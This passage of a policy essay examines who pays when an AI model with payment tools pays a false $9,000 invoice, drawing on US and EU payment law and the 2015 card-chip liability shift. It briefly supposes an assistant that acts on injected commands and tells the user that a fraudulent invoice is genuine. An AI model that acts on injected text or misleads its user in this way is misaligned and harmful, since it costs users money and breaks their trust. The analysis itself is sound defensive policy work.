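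Credit cards give consumers better protection. Federal law limits their liability for unauthorised charges to $50. It also lets them dispute a charge for goods or services that never arrived, if they write to the card company within 60 days of the statement. The dispute rule covers the false invoice even if the user clicked "allow".

Companies have much less protection. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a business usually bears the loss if its bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. This is normally true even if the attacker gained access through the company's own assistant.

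Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, banks must refund a payment that the customer did not consent to, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless there was fraud or gross negligence. The bank's record that someone used the customer's login does not necessarily prove consent. Dynamic linking, which ties the customer's approval code to a specific payee and amount, makes consent easier to prove. This evidence protects the customer if an assistant changes the payment, but counts against a customer whom the assistant deceived into approving it. Banks can agree on different terms with businesses.

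### How the false invoice would be divided

The first question about the $9,000 payment is whether the platform allowed the tool. OpenAI bans tools that transfer money, including custom connectors as well as listed plugins, so a developer who ignored the ban would have broken the contract and would owe OpenAI for any resulting claim. On Claude, the tool could have had written permission to be in the directory, or the user could have added it by hand. Anthropic requires finance connectors not to enable irreversible actions "without explicit user confirmation", so a listed tool without a confirmation step would also break the rules. Neither breach directly gives the user a refund, but either would help show that the developer was careless.

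The likely result then depends on how the payment was made and whether anyone approved it.

| How the assistant paid | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a personal account, after the user approved the payee and amount | User | User |
| Transfer from a personal account, with no approval of that payment | Bank, apart from up to €50, unless the access given earlier counts as consent | Bank, apart from $50 if the user reports it quickly, unless the access given earlier counts as authority |
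| Personal credit card | As for a transfer, though the card network's own rules may allow a refund | Card company or the payee's bank, if the user disputes the charge in time |
| Company account | Usually the employer | Usually the employer |

These are the likely outcomes before anyone sues the platform or the developer. Under the first two rows, a user who set the assistant to "always ask" and approved one bad payment may be worse off than one who never saw a prompt. This gives platforms a legal incentive to show prompts that users approve without reading, even if the prompts prevent almost no harm, because approval turns a disputed payment into an authorised one.

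Any later claim against the platform should take into account what the approval prompt displayed. If it named the false supplier and the amount, and the user had never dealt with that supplier, a court could reasonably make the user bear much of the loss. If it showed only "Run payment tool?", the user's approval is poor evidence that they consented to the payment. And if the assistant had first told the user that the invoice was genuine, the approval would show only that the user believed the platform's own product.

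The payment tool's developer has a stronger defense if it checked the payee against the user's past payments, held the first payment to a new account for a day, or asked for confirmation on its own page. The mail tool's developer probably owes nothing, because its tool delivered an email as it was supposed to. An employer that had allowed every action in advance, on an account with no spending limit, would have trouble blaming anyone else for the whole loss.

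Few people would pay lawyers to settle these questions over $9,000, so the loss usually stays with whoever bears it first. In most cases that is the user, the employer or the bank. The two companies that could have stopped the payment pay only if they choose to.

### What the card-chip rule changed

American card networks once changed who paid for fraud without waiting for the courts. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code each time. Chips help only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. For years, many American banks and shops each had reason to wait for the other. The card's bank usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought new terminals mostly saved the bank money.

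On 1 October 2015, the main card networks moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted the chip. If a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card at a terminal that could read only stripes, the shop's side paid. If the bank had not issued a chip card, or if both sides had upgraded, the bank still paid. Cardholders kept their existing protection.

Visa counted about 392,000 American shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 2.7 million by December 2017. At shops that had upgraded, it reported 76 percent less counterfeit fraud in December 2017 than two years earlier. Those shops may also have improved their security in other ways, but the chip probably explains most of the fall because it directly blocks this type of fraud.

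Criminals also shifted to remote fraud. According to the Federal Reserve, card fraud in person fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, mostly online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud increased by about $400 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip did not cause all of the rise. But a rule that covers only one route gives attackers a reason to use another.

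A similar rule for assistants could assign the $9,000 according to which control was missing. The platform would pay if it sent the payment without showing the user the exact payee and amount in text generated by its own code. The developer would pay if its service accepted a first payment to a new payee without a confirmation tied to that payment. Both conditions are easy to check from logs, without a court having to decide how careful anyone was. If both controls were in place and the user was deceived anyway, the rule would need another way to divide the loss, such as a fund that both companies pay into, with the user bearing a small fixed share.

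The comparison with payment cards is limited because no control stops injected commands as reliably as a chip stops fraud with a copied magnetic stripe, and a platform could meet the first condition with an approval prompt that users accept by habit. The rule would work better if it also took into account how many prompts the user had seen that day. It would cover payments but not stolen letters, which have no agreed price and no bank to refund the loss.

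The card networks could impose their rule because their contracts covered every bank and, through the banks, every shop, and because the fraud losses fell mainly on those banks and shops. Assistant platforms have contracts with both users and developers, but they might also have to bear the loss themselves, and so far they have used those contracts to avoid it. A payment network or a legislature would be better placed to write the rule.
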